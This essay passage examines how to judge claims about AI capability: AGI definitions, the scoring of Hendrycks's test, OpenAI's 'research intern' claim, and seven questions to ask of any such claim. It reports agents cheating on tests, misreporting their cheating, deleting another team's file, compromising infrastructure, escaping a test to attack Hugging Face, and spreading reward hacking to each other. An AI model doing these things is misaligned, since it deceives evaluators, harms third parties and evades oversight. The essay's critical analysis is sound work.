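Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked a claim of the "many tasks" kind against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definition based on performance supported it. Google DeepMind's levels, which consider both depth and breadth, put the leading models at the first level. The claim also failed Hendrycks's test and Chollet's definition, while judging it by economic definitions required evidence about whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring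 alone, and some of the evidence is already out of date. The best competition entry scored 24% on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles in 2025, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

Hendrycks's total also depends on how one combines the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a complete inability to form new memories lowers a system's score by only ten points. A system could therefore score 90 while forgetting everything between sessions, a condition that would leave a person in need of constant care. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores in ways that give more weight to the weakest abilities. An extreme example is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

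Whether zero is fair depends on what counts as part of the system. Clark and Chalmers would count a reliable notebook as memory, and a harness can save an agent's notes between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues are testing what a model can do without such help, whereas an employer would normally buy the model and the harness together. The definition's official page lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it is unclear how the agents of late 2026 would score.

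### OpenAI's "research intern"

A narrower claim should be easier to check. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had one. It uses "research intern" to mean an AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days.

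"Well-defined" excludes much of what makes research difficult. A researcher who wants to know why a new model is bad at arithmetic first has to think of possible causes and decide what would count as an answer. By the time the question has become a well-defined task, such as training the model with four particular settings and reporting its arithmetic scores, the researcher has already done a good deal of the thinking.

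"Under human direction" allows people to choose the task, correct the agent along the way and decide what the result is worth. The definition doesn't limit this help or set a minimum success rate, so a system could meet it by completing a few such tasks while failing most of them.

OpenAI could fairly reply that human interns also get well-defined tasks and a supervisor. But interns usually need less direction by the end of the summer, and some become researchers. Whether an agent improves in the same way depends on what its harness saves and what OpenAI uses for training. The word "intern" suggests this kind of growth, although the definition doesn't require it.

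Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) also points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, did the measuring and published the result. The company may well have measured honestly, but Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition should ask who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies the result and who can change the threshold.

### Seven questions

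These cases and the earlier experiments suggest seven questions to ask about any claim that an AI system can do something:

1. Which tasks did it do, and who chose them? A demonstration may show the one success out of twenty.
2. How often did it succeed? "Can" may mean once, half the time or nearly always.
3. How much did people help? Someone may have supplied the idea that made the rest easy.
4. What harness and budget did it have? GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory settings than with the basic harness.
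5. How new was the task? Claude Fable 5 made much faster progress in FireRed than in a Pokémon game without guides.
6. Who graded the work, and what did they stand to gain?
7. Did the agent cheat?

The last question can change the answer to the second. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. Strict instructions and threats of failure reduced the cheating but didn't stop it.

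Models differ a great deal in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test in which agents do ordinary jobs that offer a tempting shortcut. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates include:

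| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences are uncertain. Each model went through 25 scenarios five times, so one cheating run in 125 would produce Astra's 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

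A model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat more often on another. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its cyber skills, and that most of the models tested would not admit to cheating afterwards. Anyone relying on a particular result should therefore have someone inspect the record of that run.

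### Applying the questions to the intern

OpenAI has published enough about its research intern to answer most of the seven questions. The tasks are real requests from its staff, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI counts anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain the computers. Although its definition mentions work lasting a few days, the text of its September report gives no success rate for tasks of that length.

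The longest tasks with a published rate are those of four to eight hours, and the agents usually can't finish these without help.

The budget is large. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 a day. Researchers often run several agents at once, and in total the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek rightly warns that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and doesn't mean that each researcher's agents replace three people. Many of those hours go into attempts that fail.

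The claim's strongest point is that OpenAI's current research problems are unlikely to have published solutions that the agents could recall. But the agents may still be using familiar methods, and researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage.

OpenAI uses its own AI classifier for grading, and no outsider has checked the grades. The September report doesn't give a cheating rate for these tasks. According to the report, OpenAI found in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

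OpenAI's claim is therefore probably true by its own definition, which is easy to satisfy. A more informative claim would be that its agents, often with human help and at considerable cost, complete some clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a person most of a day. To support the part about "a few days", OpenAI could let outside researchers grade a hundred randomly chosen tasks of that length, which would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points.

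### When the effects are enough

Grady and Huang might find all this beside the point, since they write that when people want something done, how it happens matters less than whether it does. They are right about some decisions, such as how to respond to immediate danger. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents escaped from an offline cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring program. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

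The same is true of jobs. A recruiter who loses clients to a cheaper agent gains nothing from a proof that it isn't intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. OpenAI's report contains more useful evidence, such as falling attendance at sessions where staff helped researchers fix their experiments. One team has stopped holding these sessions. To plan for changes like this, people need to know what agents do, how often they succeed and what they cost.

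Definitions still matter when a contract or a law depends on them. Aguilera Briones points out that if a company's rights change once somebody achieves AGI, whoever controls the definition can decide when that happens. Defining AGI as "the ability to figure things out" would be disastrous in such a contract.

Past effects are also a poor guide when conditions change, unless we know what produced them. The recruiting agent might find excellent candidates for jobs where good people post on Twitter but fail to find good nurses. An employer who knew that the agent relied on public posts could predict this failure.

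Safety decisions need this kind of prediction too, because nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents working on problems in networks of 256, where each agent could see its neighbours' work. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that had tested its agents only alongside honest agents would have expected almost no cheating.
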